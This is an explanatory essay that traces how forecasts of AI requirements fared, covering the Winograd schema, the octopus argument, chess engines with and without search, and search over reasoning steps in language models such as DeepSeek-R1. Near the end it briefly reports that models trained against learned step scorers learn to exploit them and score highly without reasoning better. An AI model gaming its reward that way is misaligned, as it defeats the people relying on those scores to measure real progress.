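In 2011, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made entirely of such pairs. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example decades earlier. One item is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too big," followed by the question "What is too big?" Replacing "big" with "small" in both changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

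The design was meant to stop programs from succeeding by using word statistics. A program that links "it" to whichever noun usually goes with the rest of the sentence will pick the same noun in both versions, so it will get one right and one wrong and score 50%, the same as guessing. Item writers were also supposed to avoid giveaways, such as asking whether a racing car or a school bus was going "fast".

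According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original 285 items scored 57.1% in 2018. A year later a version of RoBERTa scored 90.1%, about as well as people do. RoBERTa is a Transformer trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text, and researchers trained this version further on similar pronoun problems. It had no database of facts and no reasoning module.

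In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) accept that AI systems have beaten the test. The concession carries some weight because the group includes Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two long-standing critics of purely statistical AI. They describe the items as sentences that "seem to require" common-sense knowledge, and "seem" is an important qualification. The scores refute the claim that a machine needs a separate common-sense component to pass this test. They don't show that RoBERTa had common sense, because some items may have had giveaways that nobody noticed, and the extra training may have taught it the quirks of the format.

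WinoGrande, a much larger set of similar problems from 2019, left out items that a program could solve from word associations. The best systems at its release scored between 59% and 79%, depending on how much training data they had, against 94% for people. Much of the earlier 90% score therefore probably came from such shortcuts. But removing them didn't create a lasting barrier, since by 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 87.5% on WinoGrande after being shown only five worked examples.

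### Understanding and performance

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language (the text itself) can't learn what the text means, because meaning connects words to something outside language. Guerzhoy (2024) describes their thought experiment in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*. Two people on land exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, and starts sending its own replies. The people may be fooled for a while. But the octopus has never seen the things the messages are about, so Bender and Koller held that harder questions would inevitably expose it.

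The claim that the octopus doesn't understand is separate from the claim that it will fail at some task. Even if it answered every question perfectly for a hundred years, it would still lack meaning on Bender and Koller's definition, because it would have had access only to signals. So no performance can refute the claim that it doesn't understand, and for the same reason that claim implies nothing about how well the octopus will perform.

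The claim about failure is an ordinary prerequisite claim, so a system's success can refute it. Bender and Koller's example of a hard question was a plea for help from someone who is facing a bear and has only some sticks. When they tried it on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the answers were useless, but current models give sensible advice. Sahlgren and Carlsson anticipated this in *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), where they asked what the octopus would know if it had tapped the transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for 20 years. They thought it could probably describe both bears and sticks quite accurately, although it couldn't do anything outside text.

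*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) goes further and argues that the octopus test can neither prove nor disprove understanding. People fail such tests too, so failing doesn't prove a lack of understanding. No one can prove, either, that there is a situation in which the octopus must fail.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) gives partial mathematical support to Bender and Koller's position. It considers a learner that can find out which expressions are equal in value but never what the values are. The learner can recover the relations of meaning between expressions if each one always has the same value, but if values can change with context, as they do for "he" or "here", there are languages for which no program can do this in general. The proof covers learners that must succeed on every language in a given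 class, which is much harder than learning English well enough to be useful. It also does not apply directly to today's leading models, which train on images as well as text.

When someone says that a machine doesn't really understand, a forecaster can usefully ask which task it will therefore fail at. Bar-Hillel and Pierce both gave answers, which is why later systems could show that they were wrong. If the person expects no particular failure, the remark may still be true, and it may matter for how far people should trust what the machine tells them, but it doesn't help predict when a machine will be able to do a task.

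## General intelligence, then search, in chess

For much of the twentieth century, people expected that a machine would need real intelligence to succeed at chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that anyone who could devise a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They were building one themselves, a program called NSS, which the Chessprogramming wiki dates to the same year.

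In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program limited to chess would be able to beat every human player. Programs that good would be "programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and one of them might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter reasoned that real intelligence requires the ability to step outside the system one is working in, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess.

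Both statements rest on much the same claim, that no program will play championship chess unless it can think more or less as people do. But Simon was optimistic that programs could be made to think this way, and in 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, while Hofstadter ruled out a champion that could only play chess. A chess-only computer beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

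### How a program searches

A chess program can reduce its need for judgement by looking ahead. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35 lines of play after one half-move (a move by one side), 35 × 35 = 1,225 after two, about 1.5 million after four and more than 2 trillion after eight. These lines form the game tree, and no computer could explore the tree of a whole game.

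The program therefore stops at some depth and scores each position it reaches with a formula called an evaluation function. A crude one counts 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then subtracts Black's total from White's. Better ones add terms for factors such as an exposed king.

To choose a move, the program works backwards from the scores, assuming that each side will pick what is best for itself. Suppose White can play A or B, and the program looks two half-moves ahead. After A, Black has two replies, which score +1 and +3 for White. Black will choose the first, so A is worth +1. After B, the first reply the program checks scores −2. B can't be worth more than −2, because Black could choose that reply. White already has a move worth +1, so the program can skip Black's other replies to B.

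This shortcut is alpha-beta pruning, which never changes the program's choice of move. Newell and Simon were among several people who invented it independently, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page. If the program examines the best moves first, it can look four half-moves ahead by scoring about 2,450 positions instead of 1.5 million.

IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. The Washington Examiner pointed out that this comes to 36 billion in the three minutes it had for an average move. That would not be enough to see seven half-moves ahead without pruning, which usually let Deep Blue see about twelve, and more along lines full of checks and captures. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 over six games, a margin that Chabris calls narrow in *Brave New Chess World*.

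### What Deep Blue did to the claim

Deep Blue's designers, with help from grandmasters, put a good deal of chess knowledge into its evaluation function. But no part of the machine functioned as general intelligence. After Kasparov beat an earlier version in February 1996, Davis wrote that it couldn't answer questions such as whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. It could only produce the next move. So championship chess turned out not to need general intelligence.

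The main support for the claim had been the example of human masters, who consider few positions and judge them well. There was already some evidence that a machine could play well by searching deeply instead. In 1982 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories published experiments in which he played versions of his program Belle that searched to different depths against each other. Each extra half-move of depth was worth very roughly 200 rating points. Faster computers would keep adding depth, so anyone who trusted that trend had reason to expect a champion that could do nothing except search.

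Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before Kasparov lost the match. In a February 1996 New York Times story, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said, "I used to think chess required thought." He now thought a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He still thought that music and literature required a soul. In a 2023 interview that circulated as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said AI's progress suggested that everything he used to believe "is being overturned".

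Simon drew a different lesson in the same newspaper story. He admitted that he hadn't foreseen that computers would draw level with people through brute force rather than selectivity (knowing which few moves are worth examining). But he was happy to call what Deep Blue did thinking, because its software also discarded useless moves. The philosopher John Searle called this "baloney" and said that chess was mathematically trivial because every position has an optimal move. He and Simon disagreed about whether to call Deep Blue's processing thinking, not about what the machine could do.

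Davis offered a better defence of Hofstadter. He accepted that the prediction had failed, but thought Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, finding Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploiting them, which is the ability Hofstadter had said mattered. That was a reasonable reading of the match. A year later a faster Deep Blue beat Kasparov, as Davis had allowed might happen, which left only his argument about creativity and adaptability outside chess.

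### Search becomes the requirement

After 1997, strong chess engines kept using search plus evaluation, the method that had succeeded. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief architect, predicted that the same method would produce a world-champion Go machine within ten years. *Exploring the Performance of Deep Residual Networks in Crazyhouse Chess* (2019) quotes him as expecting "brute force, basically". AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016, within the ten years Hsu predicted, but he was wrong about the method, because AlphaGo used neural networks to decide which moves to search.

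Its successor AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, did the same for chess. Its network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then grows a game tree one position at a time, favouring moves that have a high policy probability or have led to good values so far. Once the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move it has visited most. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, and still won their match. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) attributes this to the network concentrating the search on the most promising lines. AlphaZero's search was selective in Simon's sense, although its programmers had not written the selectivity in by hand.

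None of this removed search. Matthew Lai's *Giraffe* (2015) learned to evaluate positions and used that evaluation in its search, and *DeepChess* (2017) put a learned evaluation inside a form of alpha-beta search. Few people wrote that strong chess needs search, but it was a working assumption, and for a long time few groups put serious resources into doing without search.

### A network that plays without searching

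In February 2024 a Google DeepMind group released "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". This report cites the conference version, which has a more cautious title, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The group asked whether a network could learn enough from a chess engine's search results in training to play well without searching. "Amortized" means that the computation for planning is done once, in training, instead of at every move.

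They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and extracted about 530 million positions. For every legal move in each position, they gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, called action values, and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained Transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates.

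The network takes in a position and one candidate move. It doesn't output a single number but a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance. Suppose there were only three ranges, centred on 10%, 50% and 90%, and the network gave them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for some move. Its estimate would be

0.1 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.7 × 90% = 74%

The program repeats this for every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest estimate, without generating the opponent's reply.

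Memorising the answers wouldn't have been enough, since almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Only 1.33% of the group's test puzzle positions were in the training data.

In the group's tests on a small model with 9 million weights, a version that learned action values solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles, compared with 77.5% for one that learned a single value for each position and 65.7% for one that learned only to copy Stockfish's top move. Much of the difference came from the amount of data, because a position yields about 30 action values but only one top move. The group also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed, reasoning that each layer might carry out a step of something like a search. Accuracy rose from 54.7% with two layers to 81.3% with sixteen, but was no better with thirty-two.

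Larger models played better, but the gains shrank as size increased. The models with 9, 136 and 270 million weights had tournament Elo ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299. A 400-point Elo lead means that the stronger side is expected to take about 91% of the points.

Ruoss and colleagues also entered other systems in the tournament, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. They ran AlphaZero and Leela with a small search of 400 simulations per move and with no search. Without search, a program can play the move with the highest policy probability, or it can try each legal move and play the one with the best value output.

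| System | Policy only | Value only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind's 270-million-weight network | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | – | – | 2711 |

The DeepMind network comfortably beat AlphaZero playing without search and came within 171 rating points of AlphaZero playing with it. Search still helped a lot in the same table, where adding 400 simulations to Leela's value output raised its rating by 440 points, equivalent to taking about 93% of the points in a match against the version without search.

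### Is it a grandmaster?

The network's headline Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz (games of a few minutes a side) came from games against people. Against other programs on the site, it was rated 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost games while bots play on, because the two groups seldom play each other and so their ratings aren't on one scale, and because bots punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more harshly.

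The network gave many winning moves nearly the same score, so the program sometimes failed to make progress in won positions. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the program used Stockfish to check the scores and, if Stockfish confirmed them, played Stockfish's choice. Stockfish's help doesn't explain how the program reached those positions, but it means that the program didn't earn its 2895 rating entirely without search.

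Fast games also suit a searchless network, because it plays equally well at any time control, whereas a person with two hours can check for mistakes. Partly for this reason, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, who work on such networks, avoid the word "grandmaster" in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). They note that nobody has tested such a network at classical time controls, and that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings. The only other record they found of a searchless network playing a person was a five-game win by Leela's BT4 network over a player rated around 2100, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

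The same network can also have very different ratings on the same website. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report a Lichess rating above 2600 for an earlier Leela network playing without search. When Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran that network as a bot, with some randomness in its first five moves, its rating was 2099 at blitz and 2306 at the faster bullet format.

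On the other side, a member of the DeepMind team told critics online that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only two of its 365 games against people of all levels. These results seem to show that the network is very strong in quick online games, but not that it is a grandmaster, a title that players earn in long games. Either way, the claim that strong chess needs search looks doubtful if "strong" means better than most serious amateurs.

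Leela's developers had a different complaint: they had done it first. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), posted two weeks after the DeepMind paper, reported that Leela's latest networks solved more hard puzzles than DeepMind's when neither used search. This was the developers' own test, on only 1,000 puzzles, and puzzles are an imperfect guide to playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues later trained a searchless network on puzzles alone, and it got much better at puzzles while losing about 260 rating points.

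The Leela claim has nevertheless held up. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that, without search, Leela's networks are rated higher than theirs. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) repeated the DeepMind tournament with a newer Leela network of 191 million weights. That network was rated 2374 when it played its most probable move and 2466 when it chose moves by value, while DeepMind's was rated 2299. Playing the most probable move took about one fifty-sixth as much computation as DeepMind's network used.

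The Leela network that rated 2374 runs once per position and doesn't compare resulting positions. This means it isn't subject to the pedantic but reasonable objection that a program that scores all 30 legal moves and picks the best is doing a very shallow search.

### Where the search went

The DeepMind network learned from 24 years of Stockfish engine time, and Stockfish searches, so the group had moved the search from the game to the training data. The same is true of Leela. Its policy learns to match how often Monte Carlo tree search visited each move, and the network in Monroe and colleagues' tournament learned from games in which an earlier network had examined 600 positions per move.

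GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that learned chess from text rather than from a search engine, reached a rating of 1755 against bots on Lichess. That is respectable but far below the networks trained by search engines, and the human games in its training text contain the results of the players' own calculation.

Training by self-play without search is a more direct test, but so far researchers have tried it only as a final stage of training. Miłosz and colleagues started from the strongest released Leela network, let it play itself with one evaluation per position, and rewarded it for winning. In about two thousand training steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. When they removed the training term that kept it close to the original network,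 self-play collapsed to a single line of play. So a network can improve a little without search, but this one had already learned from a teacher trained with search.

The claim that a strong player must search during the game still fails, but these caveats limit what a forecaster can infer from the DeepMind result. The method needs a teacher that can already do the task, and Ruoss and colleagues say that a student is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. In a field with no good search procedure to produce the labels, somebody would have to find another source of them.

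### Looking ahead inside the network

Networks may also have learned to do some of the search themselves. A network can choose good moves by recognising patterns, for example that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually good, or by working out what will happen after the move. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs that the Leela network mentioned above does the second. That network has 109 million weights in 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

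In one of their puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, the numbers it holds for h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

To test this, the group collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't. They made a slightly altered copy of each position, for instance with one piece moved, in which the winning idea no longer worked. They ran the network on both positions, then reran it on the original after replacing the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered run. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example), the probability of the winning move fell by an amount that would turn 50%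 into 13%. Replacing the numbers for whichever unrelated square had the largest effect would on average turn 50% into about 37%.

They found a part of the network that carries information from that later square back to the square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. They also trained a small program to read the player's next move from the network's numbers. It identified the landing square correctly 92% of the time, against 15% when trained on a network with random weights.

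The swapping experiments show that the network's choice of move depends on the traces of future moves it contains, whereas a pattern-matcher might contain such traces without using them. The evidence comes from difficult puzzles that the network got right, so it doesn't show that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The experiments also followed only one line of play per puzzle, whereas search means comparing several.

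*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found faint traces of moves up to the seventh half-move. In 609 puzzles with two possible sequences of moves, interfering with the network's processing of the squares that mattered for one sequence often made it switch to the other. That is closer to a search, though a much smaller one than Deep Blue's.

The learned look-ahead can also fail to affect the move. Sandmann and colleagues applied the network's final stage to the numbers in its earlier layers to see which move it would have played at each point. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at an earlier layer but chose a different move at the end. Many of the right moves were sacrifices, and in about two thirds of the puzzles the last layers replaced them with quiet moves. When the researchers adjusted the network to put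 less weight on safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

### What explicit search still adds

An ordinary search finds the answer in those same puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses to produce its training data, and on average it put 93% of its visits on the right move. The full engine also solved the puzzles when given enough search. *CHSM8* (2026), which describes a network that takes requests about playing style, says that searchless networks still make tactical errors that an engine that searches would not.

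Unfamiliar positions are another weakness. In Chess960 the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, so studied openings are useless. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that DeepMind's network falls close to amateur level there. A chess engine that uses search works out the consequences of the rules from any position, so it depends much less on earlier examples of similar positions.

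Search seems better described as optional than as relocated. Some of it did move into training, since the searchless networks learn from data that contain the results of search, and their weights do some looking ahead. But if all of it had moved, putting search back would add little, and it adds hundreds of Elo points. DeepMind's searchless network remained about 400 points below the engine it learned from. Ruoss and colleagues write that "perfect distillation is still beyond reach" and that it's unclear whether more scale would close the gap.

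Networks without search have improved greatly. Leela's rating of 2466 without search in 2026 is about what AlphaZero achieved with 400 simulations per move in DeepMind's tournament. But a better network also guides search better. When Monroe and colleagues replaced an older network in the full Leela engine with their new one, the engine gained over 100 points, and engines using networks of this design beat Stockfish in several tournaments. Stockfish now scores positions with a small neural network, but its core search is largely the same, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Search also lets a programmer make a trained system stronger by giving it more time, which is one reason people have tried searching over reasoning steps in language models.

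Whether the claim that chess programs need search has held up therefore depends on the level of play. A neural network can beat a strong amateur without search, using a single pass per move, but no program has yet played the best chess in the world without search.

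## Search over reasoning steps in language models

In autoregressive generation, a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. The model can't delete what it has written, so a bad first step stays in the text and can affect everything after it.

In 2023 and 2024 many researchers concluded that language models would not reason well without an added search procedure, like the one a chess engine runs around its neural network. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Tree of Thoughts* that a model deciding from left to right can fail at tasks that need exploration, or where the first few decisions matter most. Their remedy was to search through a tree of partial solutions, an idea they took from Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had begun describing problem solving this way in the 1950s. Late in 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder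 of the research group fast.ai, said planning was the piece visibly missing from language models (quoted in Willison, 2023).

### The compounding-error argument

LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, was more pessimistic. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, declared that autoregressive language models "are doomed". Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

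(1 − *e*)^*n*

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Better training can reduce *e*, but if *e* stays above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide.

The arithmetic in the error-compounding argument is correct. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) notes that the argument assumes the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview from the same month as the slides (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

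The formula's main weakness is its assumption that a text which has gone wrong stays wrong, which fails when a model can notice and correct its mistakes. The formula doesn't require errors to be independent, provided that *e*, the chance of going wrong at a token given that everything before it was right, is constant.

Suppose the model goes wrong at 1% of tokens, as in the first row of the table, but once it is wrong it has a 5% chance at each token of putting things right. The share of texts that are on track settles where as many go wrong as recover:

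share × 1% = (1 − share) × 5%

The share falls to about 5/6, or 83%, within 100 tokens and is still there after 10,000. Miranda proposes a model of this kind as an alternative to LeCun's. The 5% correction rate is made up, and a real model can only correct mistakes it can detect. If it is confidently wrong about a fact, it may never correct the error.

A careful definition of "error" can save the formula. LeCun's slide shows a tree of all possible texts with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it, and an error is a token that leaves the smaller tree. If a text that contains a mistake and its correction counts as a correct answer, the mistake never left the smaller tree. But then *e* is the rate of mistakes that are beyond repair, which could be far lower than the rate of all mistakes, and the slide gives no reason to think it is constant.

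Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, challenge a different assumption, arguing that only about one token in eleven depends on distant context and that the others become more predictable as the text goes on. That alone would only slow the decay, because a very long text would still contain many tokens that depend on distant context. Their conclusion also requires the number of these tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which they hypothesize but haven't measured.

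The argument persists despite all this. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that a model cannot roll back an early error, which is true if rolling back means deleting it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version that explicitly assumes later tokens never undo an earlier mistake.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun also argued that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question, whereas people think longer about harder problems. He expected future systems to plan an answer in an abstract internal form before putting it into words, and thought their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. He was right about computation per token, but the total also depends on how many tokens the model writes, and a model can learn to write more when a question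 is hard.

### Three ways to add a search

Tree of Thoughts was the simplest proposal because it needs no training. Its best-known test is the Game of 24, in which the player uses basic arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

Yao and colleagues split each game into three steps, one equation per step. A program asks GPT-4 to propose several possible first equations, then asks it three times to rate each one as sure, maybe or impossible, depending on whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. The program keeps the five most promising partial solutions, asks for next steps from each, and repeats. If GPT-4 proposes 4 + 9 = 13, for example, the numbers left are 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24, so an accurate rating would eliminate that partial solution.

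| Method, using GPT-4 on 100 hard games | Solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | 4% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one partial solution at each step | 45% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first equation. This was good evidence that GPT-4, as it stood in May 2023, needed outside help with this kind of puzzle. But the 49% row suggests that much of the trouble came from having only one try. Nobody had trained GPT-4 to go back and try again.

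Monte Carlo tree search over text was more ambitious because it adopted AlphaZero's whole method, with partial solutions in place of chess positions. A second network, the value model, estimates how likely each partial solution is to lead to a right answer. Both networks then train on the solutions the search finds, which improves the next search.

The third proposal was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained one at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps from 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The network estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of those probabilities. A solution with steps at 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.30 scores 0.27, and one with four steps at 0.90 scores 0.66, so the program picks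 the second.

The group had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the step scores to choose one. This solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. On 234 newer science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 attempts each, choosing by step scores solved 72.9%. Choosing with a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right solved 63.8%, and taking the most common answer solved 61.3%.

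The scoring rule has LeCun's assumption built in, because one bad step permanently lowers the product of the step scores. A solution that made a mistake, noticed it and corrected it would score poorly. That was reasonable when models seldom recovered from mistakes.

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Outside analysts guessed that it used tree search and scores for individual reasoning steps.

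### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models. To make the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a language model that had only learned to predict text and trained it by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program rewards the model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded attempts more likely.

For each question, the model writes 16 attempts. A program rewards each correct final answer, checking it against the known answer or, for coding problems, running the code. It gives an equally weighted reward for using the required format. Nothing scores the reasoning itself. The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts use the required format and 4 have correct answers. The format reward is the same for every attempt,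 so it cancels out in the subtraction, which leaves a reward of 1 for the correct answers and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct attempts somewhat more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Partway through solving one equation, an intermediate version wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started over.

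R1-Zero averaged 95.9% on single attempts at the same 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues used. Comparing that with their 78.2% is unfair, because DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training, already scored 90.2%. The AIME is a better test of what the training added, because DeepSeek-V3 scored only 39.2% on it.

R1-Zero therefore shows that a language model does not need an outside search to do competition mathematics at this level. The second model, R1, is better known but provides less clear evidence, because DeepSeek also trained it on worked examples and with learned reward models for general helpfulness.

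One complication is that the starting model was trained on a great deal of human reasoning, as well as some web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned checking and backtracking from them. As a partial control, DeepSeek gave the same kind of training to a 7-billion-weight mathematics model that came out before o1. That model scored 22.3% on the AIME, far below R1-Zero but well above the 7.9% scored by its ordinary instruction-tuned version.

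The second is scale. In DeepSeek's early experiments, the method produced no meaningful gains in starting models with 7 and 16 billion weights, but began to work at 32 billion and above. A laboratory that could afford only small models might reasonably have decided that training on final answers was not worth pursuing.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on the alternatives

DeepSeek had tried both process reward models and tree search. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping process reward models. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are slow to collect. Third, a model trained against a learned scorer learns to score highly without reasoning better, so the scorer needs repeated retraining.

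The first problem with tree search was the number of possible continuations. A chess position offers about 35 moves, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible two-token continuations. DeepSeek limited the number of branches at each point, which sometimes left the search stuck among mediocre solutions. The second problem was that the value model, which guides every step of the search, was very hard to train well, so DeepSeek couldn't reproduce the cycle of improvement that had made AlphaZero stronger.

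These are one company's failed attempts, and DeepSeek warns against concluding that the methods can't work. It also found that tree search could help a finished model when guided by a pre-trained value model, and that step scores were good for ranking finished answers.

But Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reached much the same view at the same time. It trained its Kimi k1.5 model, also released in January 2025, by reinforcement learning without tree search, value functions or process reward models, and presented the simplicity as an advantage.

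Researchers still use both ideas. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts Monte Carlo tree search back into reinforcement learning to keep models improving after simpler training stops helping. Researchers have also found cheaper ways to label steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that has a model finish a partial solution many times and scores the latest step by the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer. This removes the need for human labellers, but the step scores then come from final answers. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on such scores learn to exploit their flaws.

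LeCun didn't change his mind either. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated his view in September 2025, eight months after R1 was released.

### Is a chain of thought a search?

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the training as encouraging "in-context search abilities", meaning that the model searches in the text it writes. If that is right, training has built the search into the model's weights, and the researchers of 2023 were right that a reasoner must be able to abandon a bad start but wrong to expect that this would take a separate program.

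There is limited direct evidence that language models search over reasoning steps. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start, but longer answers contain more of most words. "Wait" became common only after about round 8,000 of training, and at round 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which produced a jump in both length and accuracy. Some of the apparently sudden change may therefore be due to the higher limit. A model could also write "wait" out of habit and then continue with its first idea.

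A better test would use a problem whose whole search tree is known. In the Game of 24, a researcher can list every possible first equation and mark the dead ends. A model that is searching should abandon dead ends, try new equations, and take longer when more of the possible first equations are dead ends. The researcher could also intervene, as Jenner and colleagues did with the chess network. They could plant a false step in the middle of the chain and check whether the model finds it, or delete the abandoned attempts and check whether the model gets the final answer wrong more often when it continues from there. A model that passed these tests would be searching in every sense that matters for predicting what it can do.

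A chain of thought still wouldn't be doing what Tree of Thoughts does. A search program keeps a record of unexplored branches, so none is lost, and it can guarantee that it has covered everything down to a given depth. A chain of thought offers no such guarantee and can go in circles. DeepSeek's smaller models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

### Search in a looser form

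Explicit search has come back mostly in a much simpler form than tree search: running the model many times and choosing among the results. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME when averaged over single attempts, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from a set of attempts. The gain can be larger for weaker models. A 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output went from 55.5% to 83.3% with 64 attempts per problem. By this measure, outside search improves results in competition mathematics, but models can do well without it.

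Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 26 of 64 attempts give the right number and the other 38 are scattered over a dozen wrong ones, the right number wins easily, although most attempts failed. If the model has a false belief that leads most attempts to the same wrong number, voting selects that number. Arbuzov and colleagues conclude that repeated attempts help with slips in reasoning but not with missing knowledge.

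LeCun called generating many answers and choosing the best "incredibly wasteful", and it does use a lot of computation. But it doesn't require exploring a huge tree of continuations or judging half-finished solutions, the two problems that caused DeepSeek's tree search to fail. The attempts can also run at the same time, and the model that Google DeepMind entered for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad pursued several lines of reasoning in parallel.

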